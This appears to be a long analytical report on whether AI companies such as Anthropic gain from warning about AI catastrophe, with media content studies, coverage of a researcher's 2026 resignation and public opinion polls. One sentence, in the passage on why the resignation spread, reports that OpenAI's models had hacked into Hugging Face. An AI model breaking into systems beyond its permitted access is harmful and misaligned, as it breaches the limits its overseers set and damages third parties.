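Anthropic did use its caution to sell itself. Its founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and the Associated Press wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, was in some ways the company's main selling point. Amodei has also argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A reputation for caution is worth more if customers believe AI is risky.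 This is the most plausible way fear could help Anthropic, but it would not help a company like Meta, which has no such reputation.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that officials might single it out because of its positions on AI safety, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). The risks it listed were investigations, uneven enforcement and worse treatment over public contracts and staff visas. Some of this had already begun. In February 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department had called the company a supply chain risk. The direct loss was small, because government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, but Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that Anthropic feared the damage would spread to its commercial customers. However, the quarrel with the Pentagon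 was over how the military could use Claude, so only part of this hostility is a result of warning about catastrophe.

### Whether fear raises a company's price

The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing site, claims that fear has been worth money "in a fairly direct way". It uses the term "apocalypse premium" for the extra value and attention a company earns by presenting its product as dangerously powerful. It doesn't estimate the premium or compare companies that warn with companies that don't.

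Such a comparison would be difficult because Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026. Before then, anyone looking for the effect of a warning had only a private funding round every few months, and new models and sales figures came out between rounds. Sales alone could explain most of investors' enthusiasm. In October 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and a year later the company took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter.

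Arguments for the opposite conclusion have the same problem. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic loosened its promise to stop development if its models became too dangerous, and observes that every step came at a higher valuation. After one revision in October 2024, SaferAI, a group that grades companies on how they manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The higher valuations don't show that investors pay for less caution, because Anthropic's valuation was rising almost all the time, and almost anything it did would have come at a higher one.

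Financial journalists mostly treated Anthropic's association with danger as a problem for its IPO. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some investors might value the shares lower because the company has a legal duty to balance their interests with the benefit of humanity. When the government shut off Fable 5 that June, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, saw a new weakness in the company's case to investors. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a spoof prospectus that hastily withdraws the phrase "terminal value".

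The offering still raised a record sum, so the headlines did not frighten investors away.

### What the companies gave up

AI companies have made several apparent sacrifices, and some are better evidence of sincerity than others.

Spending on safety is the least convincing. Anthropic has hundreds of people working on safeguards, but its draft prospectus did not disclose the cost of this work. The company said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026. That is a modest share for a company whose founders left OpenAI to develop AI more safely. Amodei and Zuckerberg agree that customers want models that do as they are told, so much of this work also improves the product. A company that did not fear human extinction would still pay for a good deal of it.

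Anthropic lost some sales by holding back Mythos but gained much attention, so it is hard to say whether the decision helped or hurt the company overall.

Anthropic's promise to stop development if a model became too dangerous could have been the strongest sign of its good faith. But the original 2023 policy only implied a pause, and it let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In February 2026 the company dropped the pause, citing competition and the lack of federal rules, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Critics had taken the promise as proof of good faith, or at least had heard employees describe it that way, but Anthropic kept it only until doing so risked hurting its business. In September, ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. In its draft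 prospectus, the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier.

The training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November is therefore a change of direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

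Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training delay will cost. The company can keep selling its current models, so it loses only the extra revenue that an earlier release would have brought. If releasing the new model six weeks late cost it a tenth of its sales over six weeks, the loss would be nearly $800 million at its third-quarter rate of revenue, about twenty times what it has given to Public First. The loss could be much larger if competitors use the time to take its customers.

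Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes predictions about advanced AI, estimated in December that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and the delay does not bind anyone else. The estimate is a serious objection to the delay as a safety measure, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity, which depends on what the company gives up and not on how much the world gains. Still, if Anthropic's own research hardly slows down, the company has probably given up less than a six-week pause suggests.

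The timing supports both sides. Thezvi had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Admirers can say that Amodei went beyond what he had told investors, while cynics can say that he waited until they had paid. By then the shareholders could do little about the delay, because a single special share gives the founders a narrow majority of the votes on most matters.

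A company may delay a model because it is worried about humanity, because the model is not ready, or because a defective one would bring lawsuits, so a delay alone does not prove that the company is afraid. Zuckerberg does not claim to fear extinction, but if his account is accurate, Meta held back Muse for several months, longer than the minimum Anthropic has promised.

### Fear as a problem for the brand

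Several people who study or sell brands think the warnings have been bad marketing. Fast Company compares them to an imagined iPhone launch in which Steve Jobs dwells on how the phone might destroy people's attention spans. The magazine also contrasts the industry's talk of catastrophe with what companies offer ordinary customers, such as an email from ChatGPT suggesting that it could "draft a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting. Customers may reasonably wonder why they should accept a risk of catastrophe in return for that kind of help.

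Several heads of AI companies privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, but they disagreed about how to give a more cheerful message. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed the gloomy talk to a mixture of fundraising, self-justification, seeking an audience and "probably a little part ego".

Some evidence suggests that companies came under pressure to soften their language. The State of AI, citing Cal Newport, reported in June 2026 that the more sober investors had begun asking founders off the record to stop terrifying customers. This is a second-hand account of private conversations, but it is what one would expect if bankers thought fear was hurting sales. The article predicted that companies would replace "existential" with "enterprise-grade" as the share offerings approached.

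The prediction was half right. Anthropic's prospectus sounded more like an ordinary company than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does. But Amodei published his most alarming essay only weeks before the offering, and Altman and Musk endorsed it, so if investors had asked the three men to be quiet, the request did not work.

It is uncertain how much of the industry's unpopularity comes from the warnings. Voters have other reasons to dislike it, including lost jobs, scams and the data centres being built near their homes. On election day in 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres by August. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies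 had underestimated how much people despise the building boom and AI systems that "no one asked for", and the last thing he mentioned was the threat of AI killing us all.

The damage to the brand is also weak evidence of sincerity if nobody foresaw it. Harrison Dupré describes executives who were baffled to find that the public disliked their technology. A calculating executive could have frightened people in 2023 in the mistaken belief that it would help. That explanation was no longer plausible by September 2026, when Amodei chose to raise the alarm again. By then the polls were bad, executives were privately worried about a ban, and Anthropic had warned in a draft prospectus of political retaliation for its views on safety.

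## Who drives news coverage of AI risk

AI and extinction had already been in the headlines for four days when Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, had put them there by resigning from Anthropic. The coverage could show that reporters don't need a chief executive to frighten people about AI, and also that anyone who has worked at a frontier company can get a frightening claim into the news.

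The channel claim is that the media spread the industry's fear because the industry sets the agenda. This depends on both the sources and the tone of AI news, since companies could decide what reporters write about without making the coverage frightening. Researchers have studied both through content analysis, in which people or software classify the contents of a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results.

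### Industry sources before ChatGPT

In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60 percent of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The industry also supplied 33 percent of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government.

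Companies strongly influenced what British reporters covered, but they mostly used that influence to promise benefits from AI. The articles often presented AI as a good solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and journalists rarely asked whether something else might work better. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Musk. Some of those probably repeated his warnings, but the figure includes mentions of any kind.

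Brennen noted that news organizations had been cutting specialist reporting on science and technology. A reporter with no time to test a product has to rely more on the company's account of it, whatever the reporter thinks of the company.

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen says research gives little support to many computer scientists' private complaint that news coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. He cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that treated AI as an economic matter. A Canadian team likewise found very few critical voices in their country's established media. Nielsen accepts that some outlets play up the risk of extinction, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented, but he considers uncritical optimism the more common fault.

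### Articles that quote only the makers

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined whether an article's tone is related to whom it quotes. They collected 208 articles about AI from The New York Times (60), The Washington Post (48) and The Wall Street Journal (100), published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether each focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. The coders generally agreed closely when tested on the same articles.

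The coders also recorded whether the people cited were invested sources, meaning they had a stake in the AI product under discussion. These included university researchers who were building the product themselves, because professors can be as attached to an invention and as keen to attract funding as entrepreneurs.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
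| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The articles that cited only invested sources were the most cheerful, though they should have been the gloomiest if companies had been using these newspapers to spread fear. They were also almost four times as likely as articles with no invested source to suggest that AI would be better in future than it was then.

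Other people supplied most of the criticism. Costs dominated 56 percent of the articles that cited a company's former employees, 63 percent of those that cited politicians or officials, and seven of the eight that cited activists.

The figures don't prove that the sources caused the tone. An article about a new product will usually quote its makers and describe its benefits, while an article about a wrongful arrest will quote other people. The group with no invested source also includes articles that cited nobody. Some of these may have been opinion columns, whose writers often set out to criticize, so the gap between 71 and 12 percent may overstate the influence of sourcing.

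Journalists could also depart from their sources' views. Of the New York Times articles that cited only invested sources, 38 percent still focused mainly on AI's downsides, because the reporters added their own criticisms. At The Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7 percent.

Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned the fear of mass unemployment. The most common complaint, found in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Writers rarely used the word "superintelligence", and usually did so to criticize the idea as unrealistic. The Washington Post printed the most about extreme harm, including a warning in a column about a Google chatbot that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Even there, such warnings were a very small part of the coverage.

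In these newspapers, industry sourcing was associated with optimism much more than with fear. But the sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out and almost a year before the statement on extinction, so the companies could have changed their message afterwards. Vicsek and colleagues think that later coverage amplified talk of catastrophe.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

The AI industry remained prominent in the news after ChatGPT's release. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in The New York Times' reporting on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only about 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society groups such as charities and campaigns.

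Barakat does not give the number of articles or say what share of the industry's quotations were alarming. Some of the imbalance must also arise because reporters writing about a company have to quote it. Barakat's closer reading of the articles is more telling. The newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and it tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics. Readers could easily conclude that only people who build AI really understand it, which would make a warning from one of them especially persuasive.

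João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. That period includes the launch of ChatGPT and both of the 2023 statements. All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The reporting mostly treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, and Magalhães and Smit did not find that the papers had simply hyped the technology.

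Magalhães thinks this coverage still served the interests of the big technology companies, because journalists gave too little space to people who want to resist AI altogether. On this view, a frightening article can help a company if readers conclude that nobody can stop what the company is building. That is a more plausible way for the press to help the industry than repeating its warnings, though it doesn't fit articles about the pause letter, which demanded a stop.

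Extinction itself has taken up a small part of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort the effects by type. An article could fall into several categories:

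- 50.6 percent reported harm to society, such as lost jobs and political deception.
- 32.9 percent reported legal problems and violations of rights, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and breach of copyright.
- 7.2 percent reported existential risks, a category that included loss of control over AI.
- 1.9 percent reported environmental damage.

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3 percent of those collected. This counts against the distraction argument, because reporters wrote far more about jobs, deception and discrimination than about existential risk. Critics who care most about the environment have a better case, since existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage. But a count can't show what reporters would have written about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

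Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk most often, in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. By September 2026, some of the loudest complaints that the panic was manufactured came from the American right, so either right-leaning outlets had helped spread the fear or their politics changed later.

The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the study, mainly because of paywalls, so the sample probably under-represents subscription newspapers such as The Wall Street Journal. In a test on 1,060 summaries, GPT-4o put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category.

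The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They analysed 12,385 articles on AI's harms from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, over the same period. In every country except Israel, reporters wrote most about deliberate misuse of AI and about economic and environmental harm. In Israel, slightly more articles covered discrimination and toxic content than economic and environmental harm.

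The six-country study has no separate figure for extinction. It puts extinction in a category that also covers ordinary malfunctions, and that category accounted for 20 percent of the American articles. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI annihilating humanity or escaping control, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with easily broken guardrails. The outlets were reporting on the same companies and systems, so their own interests and audiences must have influenced which dangers they chose.

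### Who dominated the news in early 2026

The most recent figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to public relations departments. For *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), CARMA evaluated 6,006 articles published in 45 markets between January and June 2026. The report ends with advice on how companies should talk about AI, and it gives few details of how CARMA judged an article's tone. It is also careless in places. According to the summary, chief executives made up almost half of all commentators, but the chart shows 30 percent, or 55 percent including other senior executives.

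On either figure, industry executives were the largest group of commentators. Regulators made up 22 percent, academics 14 percent, and campaign groups and think tanks 3 percent. Sanchis also ranks ten "leading voices", with Musk at 30 percent, Altman at 28 percent and Amodei at 17 percent. All ten are chief executives, so the ranking compares them only with one another, not with their critics.

The three most prominent executives have all warned about extinction, but articles featuring chief executives were far more positive than those featuring any other group, largely because they dealt with productivity, innovation and economic growth. Overall, 47 percent of coverage was positive and 28 percent negative. The negative share had more than doubled since 2025, mainly because of issues such as cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, lost jobs and the military use of AI. CARMA also tracked AI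 as an existential threat, but that theme was not among the top four.

Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4 to 17 percent. Sanchis attributes this to the company's clashes with the American government over export controls and military AI. If so, the rise came mainly from politicians attacking it, which counts against the claim that companies set the agenda. But Anthropic also announced its Mythos model in that period and warned that it was dangerous, and the announcement must have added to the coverage.

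### How one resignation became world news

CARMA's figures end two months before the largest burst of AI risk coverage so far. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had also given an interview to The Wall Street Journal.

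Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years. His statements were better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than Coxon's post was, because he was senior, still worked there and was speaking for himself.

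*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Benton was less independent than he may have seemed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had left Anthropic in late August and that, as a schoolboy, he had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon.

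Coxon described what other people believed might happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for the period up to 2036. Reporters sometimes mixed up the dates. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* told Turkish readers that Coxon had said AI's builders thought it could kill humanity within ten years. The longer timeframe made Coxon's claim milder, so the reporting did not always exaggerate.

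On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate. Hinton said it was not unreasonable, and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect. Within about a day, one employee's personal estimate had gained a Nobel laureate's support on national television, which made the number sound firmer even though Hinton had hedged his answer.

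### Who spread it, and why it travelled so far

People who campaign on AI risk were among the first to share Coxon's post. According to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), three of them reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. The fourteenth person to repost it was Max Nadeau, who makes grants for AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy funded by Dustin Moskovitz.

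People with much larger and more varied audiences soon joined in, none of them speaking for an AI company. The investor Bill Ackman called the post worrying. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the political commentator Krystal Ball also responded. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

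Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million views when he resigned with a similar complaint in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma drew about a million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". One account can view a post many times, so Coxon's views may come from fewer than 100 million accounts, although Lichtenberg later writes as if each view were a separate account. But the gap between Coxon and the others is far too large for repeated views to explain.

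Coxon was less senior than Leike and his argument was not new, so neither his rank nor his message explains the difference. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent were worried about higher electricity bills. People who already resented the industry had a new reason to share bad news about it.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says events in 2026 had dried the ground out. In July OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reported that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids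 move. Claims that AI will soon be superhuman sound less fanciful when a company has just announced that its AI solved a problem no mathematician could.

According to these explanations, the companies contributed to the coverage, but not in the way cynics describe. OpenAI's products and accidents made the warning more believable, but OpenAI did not issue it, and Coxon was accusing the company of recklessness.

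Coxon's story also had most of what editors look for. It involved a threat to all of humanity, and Weiss-Blatt applies the newsroom saying "if it bleeds, it leads" to AI. It also had a named young man giving up a job that many people would envy, a conflict with a famous company and a deadline. A report on biased software for approving mortgages has few of these attractions, even if the harm is certain. News organizations compete for attention, so they have their own reasons to prefer the frightening story.

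Some of the spread may have been luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. If an early repost by a popular account was enough to start such a cascade, the size of Coxon's audience is a poor measure of how good his evidence was.

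### Whether someone organized it

The speed of the early reposts made critics suspicious. Parker Thayer, who investigates non-profit funding at the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, said the resignation appeared to be the start of a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Other supporters of AI thought the purpose was to win regulations that favoured the largest companies. These accusations contradict each other, as Trump's and Sacks's do.

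An investigation by the news site Pirate Wires strengthened the case that there was some organization behind Coxon's publicity. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires had spoken to two people familiar with the matter and seen an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. But Coxon answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public.

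If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading. Coxon gave a fuller account elsewhere. He said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, which would explain both the prompt reposts and the help with interviews. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions, and the reports do not say whether anyone paid the firm, or who. The firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction, so its client list does not show that it exists to spread fear.

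In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who entered the industry and then chose his moment to speak. He notes that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organization linked to effective altruism, has long encouraged people to take jobs at frontier AI companies and change them from within.

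Coxon's early interest in the danger is well documented, and he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But the story of a planned infiltration fits badly with what people who knew him told reporters. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. A friend had tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he carried on. Someone sent to change the company from within probably wouldn't have needed persuading. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

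Coxon also seems to have given up money. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He said he had been there for four months and some critics said less than two, but either way he left without the shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he was publicly attacking a company whose success would make him richer.

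None of this evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI arranged the resignation. Most of it points to a network of non-profit groups that wanted the warning to spread and were ready to help. Moskovitz funds some of those groups and also invested in Anthropic. But helping a former employee publicly accuse the company of behaving irresponsibly, a few weeks before it sold shares to the public, would be an odd way to promote an investment.

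### What critics said about the reporting

Critics' stronger complaint was that reporters did little to question the claims. Prospect found "dismayingly" little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from, and thought most coverage rested on the assumption that people who make the technology must know best. Emily Bender objected to how reporters chose whom to treat as experts. In her account, they listened respectfully to people from the industry, whether excited or afraid, and ignored everyone else or treated them as sceptics. Barakat had found much the same pattern at The New York Times two years earlier.

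This complaint shows what is right about the channel claim. Coxon got attention because he had worked at Anthropic, although he was not speaking for the company. A linguist or sociologist who made the same prediction would have reached far fewer people, and one who denied it would probably have reached no more. Reporters treat a job at a frontier company as a qualification to predict the future, so the industry can dominate the discussion of AI risk even when the companies are not trying to.

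Working at an AI company is a reasonable qualification for some claims about AI risk. Coxon and Hubinger had seen unreleased models and could say what their colleagues believed, which no outsider could. But knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone good at forecasting what governments, armies and criminals will do with it over ten years. Reporters could have asked the two men what people inside the companies believed, and asked others how likely the predicted harms were.

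Coxon qualified his claims in interviews. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he worried about where the pressure to move fast would lead. He also rejected the label "whistleblower", saying he had revealed no company secrets and was only repeating in public what researchers say in private. News outlets kept calling him a whistleblower in headlines, which made his opinion about the future sound like a report of wrongdoing.

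Some of the coverage was skeptical. Reporters soon investigated Coxon's scholarship, his friends and the length of his employment. They also gave considerable space to Huang, who admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of Armageddon irresponsible. However, much of this scrutiny concerned who Coxon was and who had helped him. Pirate Wires did not challenge what he had said about AI, and Townhall conceded that its findings did not necessarily disprove his claims.

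### Who pays for journalism and persuasion about AI

The money behind AI news also deserves scrutiny, and it comes from both sides. The best-known case on the alarmed side is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in established newsrooms and helps pay for them. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds groups that campaign on AI risk. A donor can influence coverage without dictating any stories, because paying for more reporters on AI produces more articles about AI.

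Tarbell says its donors have no control over what its reporters write. NBC News has disclosed in a reporter's online biography that Tarbell helps fund the reporter, but someone reading the article may never see that page.

AI companies pay news organizations too, and the known sums are much larger. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, had agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism in a deal that could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Neither payment was for favourable coverage of AI, but a publisher that expects $50 million a year from a company has a reason not to offend it. The Journal routinely mentions the deal when it writes about OpenAI.

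The New York Times has the opposite interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Its reporters still quoted people from the technology industry heavily in the three months that followed.

Campaigners also pay to reach people who don't read newspapers. ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, sponsored a 2025 video about losing control of AI, made by the popular science channel SciShow. The video told viewers about the sponsorship. On the other side, Build American AI, an offshoot of the Leading the Future political network, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in late 2025 to promote the network's aims. As a non-profit, it does not have to name its donors. Executives can often reach the same audiences for free through podcasts, which CARMA found had become an important place for them to present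 AI favourably.

Disclosing funding helps readers judge a story, but funding is a poor guide to what a newsroom will publish. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable to AI of the three newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied, and its owner has since signed a contract with OpenAI. Yet the Journal also gave Coxon his first interview.

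## What the warnings do to public opinion and trust

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay kept extinction in the news for much of September 2026, and pollsters soon asked Americans what they thought about it. Most said AI worried them, and most said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, who had given some of the loudest warnings.

### How many people are afraid

The share of people who fear extinction from AI varies a great deal with the question asked. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey for the magazine The Argument in which 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In mid-September, Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, a London research company (not the American political network that Anthropic funds). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports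 that 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk, which the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds to about two-thirds.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that an even larger share were concerned about human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the dates and sample.

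| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
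| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

These figures don't mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would not call it likely, but might call the risk moderate and would have good reason to be concerned. In the Politico poll, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 20 percent called the risk significant. The Argument's 27 percent falls between 17 percent and the combined 37 percent, so the two polls may have measured much the same opinion.

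Before the autumn, at least, few people treated extinction as a political priority. Only 6 percent of voters polled by The Argument put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI off the list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have agreed with an alarming statement they had never considered and did not quite believe. But saying that voters don't care would be too strong, because a person can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.

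### Fear and distrust in the same people

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had "not so much", and only 3 percent had a lot. Since 73 percent were concerned about AI's threat to human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47 percent must be in both groups.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, had a similar result. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. People who thought the companies had invented the danger would have no reason to say this, although "serious harm" covers much more than extinction.

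Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent.

People who distrust an AI company may still believe its warnings. Their distrust is a reason to doubt what the company says about danger only if they think it lies. If they think it is careless with other people's safety, the same warning is more frightening. A tenant who distrusts the landlord will still leave the building when he reports a gas leak, and may be angrier about the leak because the landlord was responsible for the pipes.

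Strong support for outside checks suggests that many Americans think this way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81 percent considered safety more important than staying ahead in AI innovation, while 14 percent chose innovation. These respondents seem to accept that there are risks to test for, but don't want to leave the testing to the companies.

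### How many people think the warnings are marketing

Politico's poll tested the manufactured-fear claim almost directly. About half of Americans said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The rest gave neither answer.

The pollsters also questioned 2,094 adults in France, where the results were almost the same. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, 49.2 percent thought the warnings were sincere and 25.4 percent thought they were marketing. Among people aged 25 to 34, the share who suspected marketing was 34.2 percent.

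News reports disagree about whose sincerity poll respondents were judging. The Express Tribune refers to AI leaders and Clubic to employees of AI laboratories, while Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, refers to researchers. The difference matters because someone could easily doubt Altman but believe the more than 1,200 employees of American AI laboratories who signed a letter in late July asking for slower development. If the question was about employees, more than 26 percent of Americans may think the executives are only marketing. The poll also came within a week of Coxon's resignation, when people had just heard an unusually convincing insider.

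The two options leave out half of the dispute about motives. A respondent who thinks AI leaders are afraid and also profit from saying so has to choose between the two answers. Someone who agrees with Sacks that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation has no suitable answer. Still, the figures suggest that outright cynicism about the warnings is a large minority view.

Americans seem more cynical about why AI companies promote AI than about why they warn of it. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why the companies encourage people to use the technology. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler. Many people must therefore have thought the companies had both selfish and generous motives, an answer Politico did not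 offer in its question about the warnings.

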